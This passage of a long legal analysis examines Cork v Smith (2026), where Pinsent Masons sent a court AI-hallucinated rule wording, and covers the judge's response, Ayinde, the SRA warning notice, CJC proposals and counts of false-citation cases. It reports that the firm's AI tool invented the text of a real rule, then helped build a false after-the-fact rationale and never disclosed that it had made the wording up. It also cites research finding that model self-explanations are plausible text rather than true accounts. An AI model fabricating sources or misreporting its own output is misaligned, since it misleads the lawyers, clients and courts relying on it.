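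| Paragraph (3) showed the breadth of the court's powers. | Paragraph (3) lists powers to appoint a replacement. Poulton accepts that it has no bearing on releasing a liquidator. |
| Paragraph (5) was relevant because "office-holder" includes liquidators. | Lawyer A suggested this reason to the tool after the court had complained. |

None of the three paragraphs mentions ongoing proceedings, so the letter also left the second half of the invented text unexplained.

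Mullen found the explanation "impossible to accept". In his view the second letter contained some hallucinated elements but was mainly "a construction, after the event", of a rationale that had never existed. It was harder to catch than the first letter, which anyone could have seen was wrong by looking up rule 12.37(5), because the provisions it cited were real. To see that its explanation was false, Poulton would have had to notice that combining those provisions did not produce the invented text, or find out from Lawyer A where the text had come from. She now accepts that she should have done both.

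If the firm had given the true reason in its reply and apologised properly, Mullen thought he might have concluded that no harm was done and only required the firm to pay its clients' costs of the first letter.

### Cover story or confusion?

Mullen accepted that Poulton had not intended to mislead the court, but he was less sure about Lawyer A. He saw two ways to read Lawyer A's exchanges with the tool after 30 March.

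They "might be read as an attempt to create a cover story". Lawyer A had been responsible for the first letter, and the tool had warned them that the explanation must match what had happened. Other details would also fit this reading. The tool had recommended a frank admission before Lawyer A asked for a reason for having cited paragraph (5). Lawyer A apparently never told Poulton that the text had come from AI, even when she asked about its source.

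The alternative is that Lawyer A was trying to "tease out" the tool's reasoning, without realising that it had none. Mullen based this on Lawyer A's inexperience, failure to check the tool's references and instruction that "we dont want to mislead". Lawyer A had also copied Poulton's messages into the chat, apparently without thinking about them, which suggested carelessness more than dishonesty. Cottee took a similar view from his knowledge of the two associates, and called the episode "over enthusiastic use of a new technological tool". However, he had played no part in the second letter and was responsible for supervising both associates.

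The tool's answers give this reading some further support. In the extracts that Mullen quotes, none of them disclosed that the tool had made up the wording. The 30 March answer attributed the words to Lawyer A's own message, and the 14 April answer stated only that they were not in the rule. A confused user could have concluded that the passage had some real basis still to be found.

If Lawyer A was looking for that basis, they could not have relied on the tool to reveal it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study in which six leading models judged the age of writers, were told the right answers, and were then asked to explain their reasoning. The study concluded that the 603 explanations were better read as plausible text than as a record of how the models had reached their judgments.

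The request to "build in" a reason is hard to reconcile with trying to find out the tool's reasoning. Lawyer A proposed a reason for citing paragraph (5) and had the tool write it into the letter, without asking why the tool had cited that paragraph. This could still have been a muddled guess at what the tool had meant, made under pressure and with a supervisor asking for an explanation.

Mullen thought that poor judgment and a "serious lack of care", rather than dishonesty, might well explain both letters, but he made no final finding. He would have needed evidence and submissions from Lawyer A before forming a settled view on whether there might have been a contempt of court. He left it to the SRA to investigate whether Lawyer A had honestly believed what the letters said.

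## How the court found the error and chose its response

Mullen read the first letter when he returned to court after the Easter vacation. He looked up rule 12.37(5) and did not find the quoted words. In case the firm had copied a real provision and given it the wrong number, he read the other block transfer rules and then searched the whole of the 2016 Rules. Mullen wrote that when this search failed, his first thought was "inevitably" that an AI had hallucinated the text during the firm's research.

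He did not raise this suspicion with the firm straight away, and the court office's email of 14 April did not mention AI. (A commentary by the law firm Conyers says the judge asked about AI before the second letter, but he first asked in his order of 16 April.) The firm therefore had a chance to volunteer the true explanation, and its failure to do so later counted against it.

The error was found because the judge knew the subject. Ward-Brennan makes the same point, and warns that clients may be slower than a judge to spot such mistakes. Nobody else in the case was likely to check the rule, because it seemed to permit the release that the applicants had asked for and that would benefit Mark Smith, the outgoing office-holder. A judge with less experience of block transfers, working through a day's paperwork, might well have accepted the quotation, since it came from a large firm and answered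 the court's question exactly.

### The order for evidence

The first letter had made Mullen worry that Pinsent Masons was taking a "cavalier attitude" to accuracy. The second letter seemed to him an untruthful attempt to explain away the first. He now wanted to know whether there was reason to think anyone had meant to mislead the court, and whether he could rely on the documents supporting the application.

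On 16 April he ordered the writer of the letters, whom he took to be Samantha Poulton, to file a witness statement by 4pm on 30 April. She had to explain why the first letter set out a text that did not exist, and say whether AI had generated that text or anything in the application. If her explanation differed from the one in the second letter, she also had to say why the firm had written that letter as it did. The partner responsible had to confirm whatever he knew about the same matters. Anyone who wanted to stand by the "summary conclusion" would have to do so in a witness statement and confirm it in court.

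The statements confirmed that Lawyer A had used AI for both letters, and Poulton attached her emails and Teams messages with Lawyer A. None of the directions that Mullen quotes called for the AI tool's records, but the firm's compliance officer produced the 59 pages of transcripts. Mullen gave the firm credit for being "full and frank". Without the transcripts, the court would have known that AI was involved, but not that the tool's responses to Lawyer A had repeatedly included advice to check the rule, or how the false explanation in the second letter developed.

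The court received nothing in response to the order from Lawyer A, who had done the most to write the letters. Mullen therefore did not know how much of the firm's account Lawyer A might dispute or what they might add, which limited what he could fairly decide about Lawyer A.

### *Ayinde v Haringey*

Mullen looked to the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) for guidance on what to do next. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, gave the judgment for herself and one other judge. It covered two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before a court. Other judges had referred both cases under the *Hamid* jurisdiction, the court's inherent power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it.

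In the case that gave the judgment its name, a man challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision about his priority for housing. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five court decisions that did not exist. She also wrote that a statute required the council to provide accommodation during the review, when the statute only allowed it to. The council's solicitor could not find the cases and asked for an explanation. Forey drafted a reply that treated the errors as cosmetic and declined to explain them. A solicitor at the law centre that had instructed her approved it after changing "me" and "I" to "we". A judge later ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, and the court never received a coherent account of where the cases came from.

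The other case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and one of its companies. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools among other sources. Of the 45 citations in the papers, 18 were to cases that did not exist. As in *Cork v Smith*, the judge found the problem while dealing with an application without a hearing. One of the invented decisions carried the name of that judge, Dias.

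*Ayinde* held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise a client or address a court. The sources Sharp listed were the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they would be responsible for relying on a trainee's work. Sharp also warned that AI tools may attribute to a genuine source a passage it does not contain, which is what happened with rule 12.37(5).

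The duty to check applies to AI research generally, so it covered the tool Pinsent Masons was piloting internally, even though Sharp's warning about unreliable research tools referred to "freely available" ones. (Basra's *Cork v Smith*, a commentary for the law firm Nelsons, wrongly describes Pinsent Masons' tool as freely available.) Lawyer A could not have met this duty by asking the tool about its own answer. An earlier tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the danger by telling a tool not to answer when unsure and asking it about weaknesses in their case. The High Court in *Ayinde* doubted that this made much difference and called checking against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard".

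When a lawyer breaches these duties, the court can admonish the lawyer publicly, make a costs order, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or refer the matter to the police. A wasted costs order makes lawyers pay the unnecessary costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. Police referral is for the most serious cases, where someone may have deliberately used false material to pervert the course of justice, an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Long before current AI tools existed, a court imprisoned a barrister for 12 months for deliberately causing someone else to put a fake authority before a court.

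### The seven factors

The choice among those responses depends on the facts, and *Ayinde* listed seven factors likely to matter. Mullen considered them all, though he dealt with some together.

| Factor in *Ayinde* | How Mullen applied it |
|---|---|
| The importance of setting and enforcing proper standards | The duty not to mislead applies in every case, but the court was especially vulnerable here because nobody opposed the application. |
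| How the false material came before the court | Poulton and Steven Cottee, the partner, did not mean to mislead. Lawyer A had apparently not been candid with them, but they should have checked the work. |
| Whether the court received an immediate, full and truthful explanation | It did not, because the second letter was also misleading. Poulton and Cottee gave frank accounts after the order of 16 April. |
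| Steps to mitigate the damage | The firm agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs and was reviewing its AI policies and safeguards. |
| Time and expense for other parties, and the court's resources | The cost to the parties was minimal, as far as Mullen knew. The court had already wasted a good deal of time. |
| The effect on the underlying case | It was modest. The applicants obtained the substance of the order they wanted, after some delay. |
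| Dealing with cases justly and at proportionate cost | Other cases needed the court's time too, which counted against holding more hearings. |

The firm did worst on its explanation. Under *Ayinde*, the court considers whether the explanation was immediate, and the firm gave a frank account only after a judge had rejected two letters and ordered sworn evidence. Mullen still gave Poulton and Cottee credit for that account. He thought their statements must have been difficult to write and that both solicitors had behaved "entirely properly" in providing them.

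The limited harm helped the firm, but it was limited largely because the judge did not believe the first letter. If he had, he might have released a liquidator from liability under a power that no rule contained. Gatehouse Chambers rightly observes that a hallucination in high-stakes, contested litigation could have had catastrophic results, such as a lost trial, although an opponent would also have had the chance to catch the error. The factors on expense and effect measure the harm that occurred, so a lawyer whose false statement is caught early will do better on them than one who makes the same mistake before a less attentive court.

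### Why he did not pursue contempt

Contempt of court is interference with the administration of justice, and a person can commit it by putting false material before a court, intending the court to treat it as genuine. The maximum prison term is two years. According to *Ayinde*, the person must have known that the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so negligence about its truth is not enough. This must be proved to the criminal standard.

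If a judge considers that someone may have committed a contempt, rule 81.6 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires the judge to decide whether proceedings would be appropriate, even if no party asks for them.

For Poulton and Cottee, whose honesty Mullen accepted, the inquiry ended at the first stage, because carelessness was not enough.

Lawyer A's case was harder because the records were consistent with either dishonesty or carelessness. Mullen could not settle the first stage without hearing from Lawyer A, who had a right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. He decided that taking the question further would be disproportionate, because Lawyer A was inexperienced, the error had done little harm to the case, and the SRA could investigate promptly without using more of the court's time.

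He also thought the SRA was better placed to examine how all three solicitors dealt with one another. This fits the evidence, since the false quotation passed between them before it reached the court. Edward Levey KC, a barrister who specialises in professional negligence, told the Law Gazette that AI can make junior lawyers more confident and less inclined to ask for help, while leading senior lawyers to overestimate what their juniors know. Contempt proceedings against Lawyer A alone would have been a poor way to examine that kind of problem.

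The High Court had reached a similar result in *Ayinde* for different reasons. It held that Forey's case did pass the first stage, because she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it in a witness statement, and either would be contempt. It still declined to start proceedings, partly because she was extremely junior and her training and supervision also needed investigation. It added that this decision was "not a precedent" and that lawyers who ignored their obligations risked severe sanctions.

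Mullen did not treat *Ayinde* as a precedent for leniency. He had a stronger reason to stop than the *Ayinde* court did, because he had not found that Lawyer A's conduct passed the first stage. But the *Ayinde* court stopped partly because Forey had already faced criticism in a public judgment, and that reason was much weaker for Lawyer A, a solicitor whom nobody outside the firm and the regulator could identify.

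### Anonymity

Mullen kept Lawyer A anonymous for reasons of fairness and court time. The firm's duties to its employee did not oblige him to do so. In *Linda Lu v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, a judge allowed three law firm employees to remain anonymous, "not without hesitation". The judge thought they probably had a contractual right to anonymity against their employer in internal disciplinary matters, but that this right did not bind the court and might have to give way to open justice.

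Courts can also let someone respond on this question in writing, without a further hearing. In a family case in Bournemouth, a recorder (a part-time judge) found that a woman had cited false cases in her written argument. According to the Law Gazette, he invited written submissions on whether to name her and accepted that she had not intended to mislead the court, but remained concerned that she was minimising what had happened. The Law Society of Ireland's *English court names barrister over AI errors* (2026) reports that he decided to name her because she had presented herself as a lawyer offering paid work to the public.

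Mullen could have asked for written submissions too, so saving court time is not a complete answer. But the recorder was dealing with someone who had taken part in the case and presented the false material herself. Lawyer A was a junior employee whose supervisors had between them approved both letters, and the judgment's criticism would be very damaging if Lawyer A were named. Naming Lawyer A without findings of fact or any evidence from them would have carried a high risk of unfairness. The result is still uneven, because the public judgment names the two solicitors whose honesty the judge accepted but not Lawyer A, whose honesty he questioned.

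### Costs and the referral to the regulator

Pinsent Masons' barrister, Paul Mitchell KC, argued that the court did not need to do more because the firm had reported the matter to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Nobody else appears to have lost money, since Smith took no part in the hearing. A wasted costs order would therefore have achieved little.

The firm's self-referral to the SRA did not name the person the evidence called "Lawyer A". After the hearing, Lawyer A emailed the SRA to identify themselves, and the firm's compliance officer confirmed that this email formed part of the firm's report. Mullen was then satisfied that the SRA had everyone's details and did not make a referral of his own. He ordered the firm to send the SRA a copy of his judgment within two working days.

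Basra's commentary is therefore wrong to report that the court referred the matter, and also that it found breaches of the SRA's code of conduct. Mullen saw "at the very least, a prima facie case" that the lawyers had breached their duties not to mislead the court and not to waste its time, meaning that the evidence pointed to a breach unless they could answer it. He left the SRA to decide whether there had been any breach and what the penalty should be.

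In *Ayinde*, by contrast, the High Court made its own referrals of Forey and the solicitor in the Qatar case, although both had already reported themselves. The practical difference is small. A court that makes a referral can tell the regulator what it wants investigated, and Mullen did this through the judgment that he ordered the firm to send. He thought it particularly important for the SRA to explore two questions:

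- How far did Lawyer A check the references that the tool supplied and, in light of that, did they honestly believe what the first letter said?
- Why did Lawyer A produce a misleading explanation in the second letter and, given their exchanges with the tool and with Poulton, did they honestly believe it?

He added that the SRA could consider any training Lawyer A had received on AI, and what they therefore knew or should have known about how it worked. Both questions concern Lawyer A's honesty, the issue he had been unable to resolve. Neither covers whether the firm had prepared its staff properly before giving them the tool, although *Ayinde* had warned that courts would ask whether the leaders of firms and chambers had met their responsibilities. Mullen quoted that warning and took account of the firm's later improvements, but did not separately assess its management before March 2026.

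### Does the outcome fit *Ayinde*?

The lawyers in *Ayinde* had argued that public admonishment was punishment enough. The court accepted that such criticism has an effect, but held that admonishment alone was unlikely to be enough "save in exceptional circumstances", because of the damage fake material does to the administration of justice. It also thought a court would usually need to refer the lawyer to a regulator.

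Mullen applied that directly. He called *Cork v Smith* "plainly a case where admonishment is insufficient", since the firm had misled the court twice, and decided that the SRA also needed to be involved. Legal Futures reported that he considered the self-referral and the published criticism a sufficient sanction. That is slightly misleading, because a referral is not itself a penalty but the start of a process that may lead to one.

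Most legal commentary treats the result as conventional. Conyers goes through the seven factors and presents the outcome as proportionate, noting that the firm cooperated, disclosed the transcripts and compensated its clients. The law firm SHMA (2026) considers the decision consistent with *Ayinde*, though it mainly argues that lawyers remain responsible for checking their work. Courts had also told lawyers to expect referral. According to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, the Upper Tribunal warned in *Munir*, earlier in 2026, that failing to supervise the use of AI properly would probably lead to a referral to the SRA.

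Outright criticism of the outcome as too lenient is harder to find, but there are grounds for it. 11KBW (2025), the chambers of a barrister who had appeared in *Ayinde*, predicted that courts would become less forgiving of individual lawyers who misused AI, and of firms and chambers that had not guided and trained them adequately. A year later, a large, well-resourced firm misled a court twice, and the court required little of it beyond what it had already volunteered to do. Basra, who otherwise approves of the decision, stresses that regulators still needed to examine the firm's conduct, despite its reporting itself and paying costs.

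It is hard to judge how much the admonishment itself hurts. Mason writes that the judgment alarmed many law firm leaders, which suggests that public criticism can still frighten a profession that depends on its reputation. But Mason also says that courts admonish someone over AI almost every week, which suggests that the warnings are not working well.

Mullen said that a frank reply and an apology might have ended the matter, apart from some costs. This is the part of his judgment that is hardest to reconcile with *Ayinde*, which regards even a harsher outcome, admonishment alone, as rarely enough. But he raised it only as a possibility, and *Ayinde* does make a prompt and truthful explanation a reason for leniency. A solicitor who has just discovered a false quotation is also more likely to admit it if doing so can end the matter. The danger is that firms come to see an invented source as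 a minor mistake, provided that they apologise quickly when a judge notices.

Mullen's response is defensible on the facts he had. The supervisors had been negligent but apparently honest, and he could not fairly punish Lawyer A without hearing from them. But the response satisfies *Ayinde* only because the SRA could take the case further. If the SRA does nothing, the firm and its lawyers will face only a published rebuke and costs that the firm had already agreed to pay.

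## What the regulator and rule-makers have done since

More than six months after the judgment, the SRA does not appear to have published any decision about Pinsent Masons or the three solicitors. In May, LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) described the firm and all three as referred to the regulator, which is right in substance because the firm's report to the SRA covered all of them. The SRA disclosed in August that it had AI investigations under way, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*, but this does not establish that Pinsent Masons is the subject of one.

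It would be a mistake to read much into the delay, because Mullen left the SRA the hardest question, whether Lawyer A had been honest. (An SRA decision of February 2026 about another Pinsent Masons employee predates the court's query and has nothing to do with it.)

The most serious penalty for a lawyer is losing the right to practise. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reported that the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal had struck off a registered foreign lawyer for using misleading AI-generated quotes and citations. He was defending himself in an existing disciplinary case when he used them, so his punishment is a poor guide to what might happen in Cork v Smith.

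### The warning notice

On 17 August 2026, the SRA published *Misuse of AI*, a warning notice to all the firms and individuals it regulates. The notice sets out how the SRA thinks existing rules apply to AI and creates no new ones. Anyone who fails to have proper regard to it risks disciplinary action. Pinsent Masons sent its letters four months earlier, so the SRA could not fairly blame the firm's lawyers for ignoring the notice, but they already owed the duties it describes.

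The SRA has two main concerns. The first is that AI misuse will put false information in "court, or other, documents", a phrase broad enough to cover a letter. The second is client confidentiality. A solicitor who pastes a client's papers into a public chatbot will probably breach confidentiality, and the client may permanently lose legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer private. The SRA warns that paid tools can also be unsafe, and that firms with in-house systems still have to protect client data. Mullen criticised Pinsent Masons over accuracy and candour, which fall under the first concern.

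The SRA's notice mentions *Cork v Smith* in one sentence, as a case in which the court "again reiterated" lawyers' responsibilities and how courts will view unchecked hallucinations. The notice gives none of the facts, and it covers *Ayinde* and the Bournemouth family case at greater length.

The most specific advice on checking in the SRA's notice does not quite fit what went wrong at Pinsent Masons. The SRA advises solicitors to make sure that "named case law authorities" are genuine and relevant, have a verifiable citation and support the argument. The firm's false authority was legislation, with a real rule number but invented wording. A solicitor who followed the advice literally could check every case in a letter and never open the 2016 Rules. Elsewhere the SRA repeats the reminder from *Ayinde* that lawyers must verify everything in their submissions, which covers legislation, but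 a sentence about invented wording in real provisions would have been more useful.

### How the code applies to this case

The notice relies on two codes of conduct, one for solicitors and one for firms. The table lists the main paragraphs of the codes alongside the facts that the SRA could examine. None of these facts is a finding of breach.

| Paragraph | Duty | What happened in *Cork v Smith* |
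|---|---|---|
| Solicitors 1.4 and firms 1.4 | Do not mislead the court, or allow others to | Samantha Poulton and Steven Cottee accept that both letters misled the court. Mullen accepted that neither of them meant to. |
| Solicitors 2.4 | Put only properly arguable points to the court | The first letter claimed that rule 12.37(5) gave an express power of release. The rule is about who may apply. |
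| Solicitors 2.5 | Do not commit contempt of court | Mullen took the question of contempt no further. |
| Solicitors 2.6 | Do not waste the court's time | The judge searched the rules, ordered witness statements and held a hearing. |
| Solicitors 3.2 | Provide a competent and timely service | The clients waited longer for their order and had to change solicitors. |
| Solicitors 3.5 | Supervise effectively, and remain accountable for the work | Both supervisors approved the first letter without reading the rule. Nobody sent the second letter to Cottee. |
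| Solicitors 3.6 | Make sure that the people you manage are competent and up to date | The judgment does not record what AI training Lawyer A had received. |
| Firms 2.1 | Have effective governance, systems and controls | The AI policy required a qualified person to check AI-assisted work. The check did not include looking at the source. |
| Firms 4.3 | Make sure that managers and employees are competent and up to date | Poulton knew that Lawyer A sometimes used AI, but had not heard of hallucinations. |
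| Firms 4.4 | Have an effective system for supervising clients' matters | The first letter passed two approvals in an hour. |
| Firms 9.1 | The compliance officer must take all reasonable steps to ensure compliance | The compliance officer gave the court the chat transcripts and the AI policy. Mullen did not separately assess how the firm was managed before March 2026. |

The SRA's general principles also require honesty, but the codes allow a wider inquiry than the one Mullen suggested. Under the notice, supervisors may be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review, even if they did not know about them. Mullen accepted that Poulton and Cottee were honest, which does not rule out a breach but should count heavily in their favour on any penalty.

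The firm's position is harder to assess. It had a policy, and one bad letter does not prove that its system is ineffective. The SRA could look into matters the court did not examine in detail, such as training records, the pilot's instructions and whether other lawyers using the tool told their supervisors about it. If most of them did, the failure looks like an individual one.

Cottee and Poulton both had enough experience to supervise a firm's regulated work. The notice points out that a supervisor must have practised for at least three years, and both had practised for much longer.

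The notice does not require firms to make staff disclose their use of AI to supervisors, or to have a second person check quotations. The SRA describes its approach as "outcomes-focused", meaning it sets standards and lets firms decide how to meet them. This approach makes sense for a regulator whose rules cover both sole practitioners and international firms, but it also means a firm could read the notice, keep a policy much like the one Pinsent Masons already had, and reasonably believe it complied.

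The Law Society welcomed the notice. Its vice-president, Brett Dixon, praised it for clarifying how AI affects solicitors' work, particularly in relation to the courts and confidentiality, according to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*. He added that the SRA would need to keep providing "swift and clear guidance" as the technology changed. Others thought the SRA had been slow. Cox (2026) quotes one such reaction in the title of an article on the notice's merits and pitfalls, *'Shocked it has taken them so long'*. The SRA had published a report on the risks of AI in 2023, but it did not issue the warning notice until more than a year after *Ayinde*.

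### Forty-two reports

The SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. Some came from senior judges and several from solicitors reporting themselves. Pinsent Masons had reported itself by the hearing on 18 May, so its report is presumably among the 42.

Each report is an allegation or an admission that the SRA has yet to assess. The SRA referred to "potential misuse", and the Law Gazette overstated this by calling them "reports of AI-related wrongdoing". The investigations the SRA has opened cover supervision and confidentiality as well as inaccurate citations, so 42 is not a count of hallucinations.

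The number shows that *Cork v Smith* was not a one-off, and that the SRA has enough cases to compare how different firms went wrong. Working out how often solicitors put false material before courts would also require knowing how many documents they prepare with AI and how many errors go unnoticed. Errors are most likely to go unnoticed in unopposed applications like the one in *Cork v Smith*.

The figure also does not show whether the problem is growing, because the SRA gave no number for the year before. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because the count began soon after *Ayinde* said courts should usually refer lawyers who cite false authorities, and that alone would produce more reports.

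### The supervision guidance

The SRA published new guidance on supervision on 12 June 2026, three weeks after the judgment in *Cork v Smith*, but wrote it in response to a different case, *Mazur* (SRA, 2026). In *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal confirmed in March that unqualified staff may lawfully carry out litigation tasks on behalf of an authorised person such as a solicitor (Solicitor News, *SRA updates supervision guidance following Mazur ruling*). The authorised person has to keep responsibility for the work and exercise proper direction, supervision and control.

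The guidance grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. It allows firms to supervise through set procedures as well as by reviewing individual files, as long as unusual problems go to someone qualified. In its examples, a solicitor who oversees paralegals through structured workflows, regular meetings and quality checks could comply, but one who has their own caseload, supervises ten paralegals and reviews their work only every few months would not.

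The guidance allows firms to use AI to support supervision, provided that an authorised individual remains accountable for the process and the work. That addresses a different problem from the one at Pinsent Masons, where a junior lawyer used AI and the supervisors were human. *Mazur* has no direct bearing on the case either, since Lawyer A was a qualified solicitor.

Some of the general advice fits better. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) concludes from the guidance that supervision arrangements on paper are not enough, and that everyone involved has to understand them. If Cottee and Poulton had agreed which of them should check the law, she might not have relied on his approval of the first letter. The advice to refer unusual problems to someone more senior is less helpful, because a judge's query about the court's powers is the kind of problem that should go to a partner, and the first reply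 did go to one.

### Who would have to declare the use of AI

When Pinsent Masons sent its letters, English lawyers had no general duty to tell a court that they had used AI. Guidance issued to judges in October 2025 said that lawyers who use AI responsibly need not usually mention it, though a judge might sometimes have to ask whether they had checked their research.

The Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises ministers, judges and the committee that writes the civil court rules, was already considering whether to change this. Its working group included representatives of the Law Society and the Bar Council, according to the CJC's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. The group consulted on an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, dated 17 February 2026, a month before the application in *Cork v Smith*. *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation*,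 on Pinsent Masons' own news site, quoted an expert who expected the consultation to produce sensible guardrails but wanted more precision.

The interim report described the danger more precisely than the SRA later did, warning of invented "references to legislation" as well as invented cases. It said that relying on either in court would breach lawyers' existing duties. The working group's final report followed at the end of October, with 15 recommendations.

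| Document | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case, which set out each side's claim or defence | No declaration if the document names the lawyer responsible for it | No general duty to declare |
| Skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents | The same | No general duty to declare |
| Witness statements | For trial statements, a declaration that AI did not generate or rephrase the content | A declaration by witnesses of fact that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
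| Expert reports | The expert explains any use of AI beyond routine tasks such as transcription, and names the tools | A declaration if AI generated or influenced the substance, with enough detail for others to test it |

The dividing line is between argument and evidence. A witness statement should be in the witness's own words, and a tool that improves the wording may also change the meaning. In July, Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reported that people in the field worried during the consultation that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". A legal argument is different because a lawyer takes responsibility for it and the court can check it against the law.

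The Civil Justice Council gave practical reasons too. Legal software increasingly has AI built in, so lawyers may soon find it hard to tell when they have used it. A declaration could also prompt further questions and cause delay. The working group was wary of making lawyers name the tool, in case that seemed to shift responsibility from them to the software. Its members disagreed about whether legal research tools should count. The Bar Council (2026) had argued in its response that barristers' existing professional standards were robust enough.

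The final report asks for a new practice direction, an official supplement to the court rules. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) says the direction would bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy and verification and explain the sanctions for misuse. The working group also wanted regulators to consider joint guidance and ensure that professional training covers AI, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). These remain proposals until the rule committee acts on them.

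Lawyers soon found it unclear what counts as AI "influencing" evidence under the declaration for witnesses, and even routine preparation and research might be caught, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* in November. For example, a witness might ask a chatbot to summarise two years of emails, read the summary, and then write a statement without further help. The words would be the witness's own, but the summary could have affected what they remembered. The working group had stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI, not the use itself, but that does not settle such a case.

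The proposal on experts has moved faster. In November, a judge told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, in line with the CJC's recommendation, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026).

### Would a declaration have caught the letters?

The October recommendations would not have required a declaration in either of Pinsent Masons' letters. The interim report does not mention letters to the court, but its category of advocacy documents covers every kind of briefing document that lawyers use to present a client's case. If any category includes a letter arguing that the court has a particular power, it is this one. Under the February proposal, such a document needed only the name of the lawyer taking responsibility. Both letters named Poulton as the contact, but that did not lead her to check the rule. Formally accepting responsibility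 for the contents might have made her more careful, but she would not have learned from it that AI was involved.

The working group also consulted on the alternative of making lawyers declare any use of AI in these documents. A federal court in northern Texas already requires a similar disclosure on the first page of a brief. A declaration in the draft of the first letter would have told Poulton and Cottee that AI had been used, which neither of them knew. It is less certain that they would have acted on this, since Poulton had not heard of hallucinations and general warnings about AI have had weak effects in experiments. The declaration would have made little difference to Mullen, who looked up the rule anyway.

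A declaration would have mattered more in the second letter, because the firm could hardly have disclosed the use of AI and still described the invented text as a summary of its own reading. But the declaration would have depended on Lawyer A, who apparently never told Poulton about the tool.

Some courts also require lawyers to state that they have checked their citations. In New South Wales, lawyers who use AI to prepare written submissions must confirm in the document that their citations and legislative references exist, are accurate and are relevant. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they have verified every citation. Of all these rules, this kind would have had the best chance of stopping the first letter, because nobody could honestly have signed the statement without looking up rule 12.37(5). It would have been less likely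 to stop the second letter, which cited real provisions.

The failure on 30 March came partly from each supervisor relying on someone else. A certificate would have required one named person to state that they had read the rule, although an English lawyer who ignores the existing duty to check sources may sign a certificate just as carelessly. The certificate would not need to mention AI, which would avoid the CJC's worry about tools that lawyers cannot tell they are using.

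The witness declaration the CJC has proposed might have eased Mullen's doubts about the application itself. If it covers statements supporting applications as well as trial statements, Anthony Cork would already have declared in his witness statement whether AI had generated his evidence.

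## How the case compares with other false citations in court

### Counting the cases

The barrister Matthew Lee collects UK court and tribunal decisions that involve false citations. When he wrote about the first of them in February 2025, he knew of only two or three. The total was 38 when Doughty Street Chambers, where he practises, published an update early in 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 on 28 October.

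A law firm misleading the High Court, as Pinsent Masons did, is not typical of the 100 entries. Lee classes 64 as involving people without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers or law-firm teams. The 64 include lawyers who represented themselves, so the second figure slightly understates the number of lawyers. The remaining 18 entries are mixed, unclear or something else. Employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer, account for 45 entries, and the High Court for 17.

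The collection includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly, and that his classification is provisional. He also warns that he counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments.

The collection, like the 42 reports to the SRA, cannot give error rates, so it does not show who makes mistakes most often. People without lawyers could account for most of the entries simply because they write most of the documents in the tribunals concerned.

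The main international count is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. In a description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin limits the database to legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of argument. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so the two totals cover different sets of cases.

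Earlier snapshots of Charlotin's database show how fast it has grown. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives the first two figures below, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the third.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
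| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The pace nearly doubled around the end of 2025 and has been steady since. eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the earlier rise, because detection had not turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weaker than it looks, because judges and opponents had less reason to suspect AI in those years, and a false citation they missed would have left no decision for Charlotin to find later.

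### Five other cases

The Upper Tribunal dealt with two immigration cases in one judgment, which is dated November 2025 but has a 2026 citation. In the first, named *UK* after the anonymous appellant's initials, an adviser relied on a Court of Appeal decision called *Horleston*. No such decision exists, and the citation he gave belongs to an equal pay case. The tribunal noticed and asked him whether he had used a large language model. He replied the same day that the mistake was human error and that he could "confirm unequivocally" that no such model had been used.

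The adviser later went through his browsing history but could not explain the citation. He guessed that he had clicked on Google's AI Mode by accident. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the panel (Lindsley, Keith and Blundell, 2026) tried Google's AI and got the names of the judges who had supposedly decided *Horleston*. When it reworded the question, it got different names. The panel would have referred the adviser to his regulators if he had not reported himself the day before the hearing.

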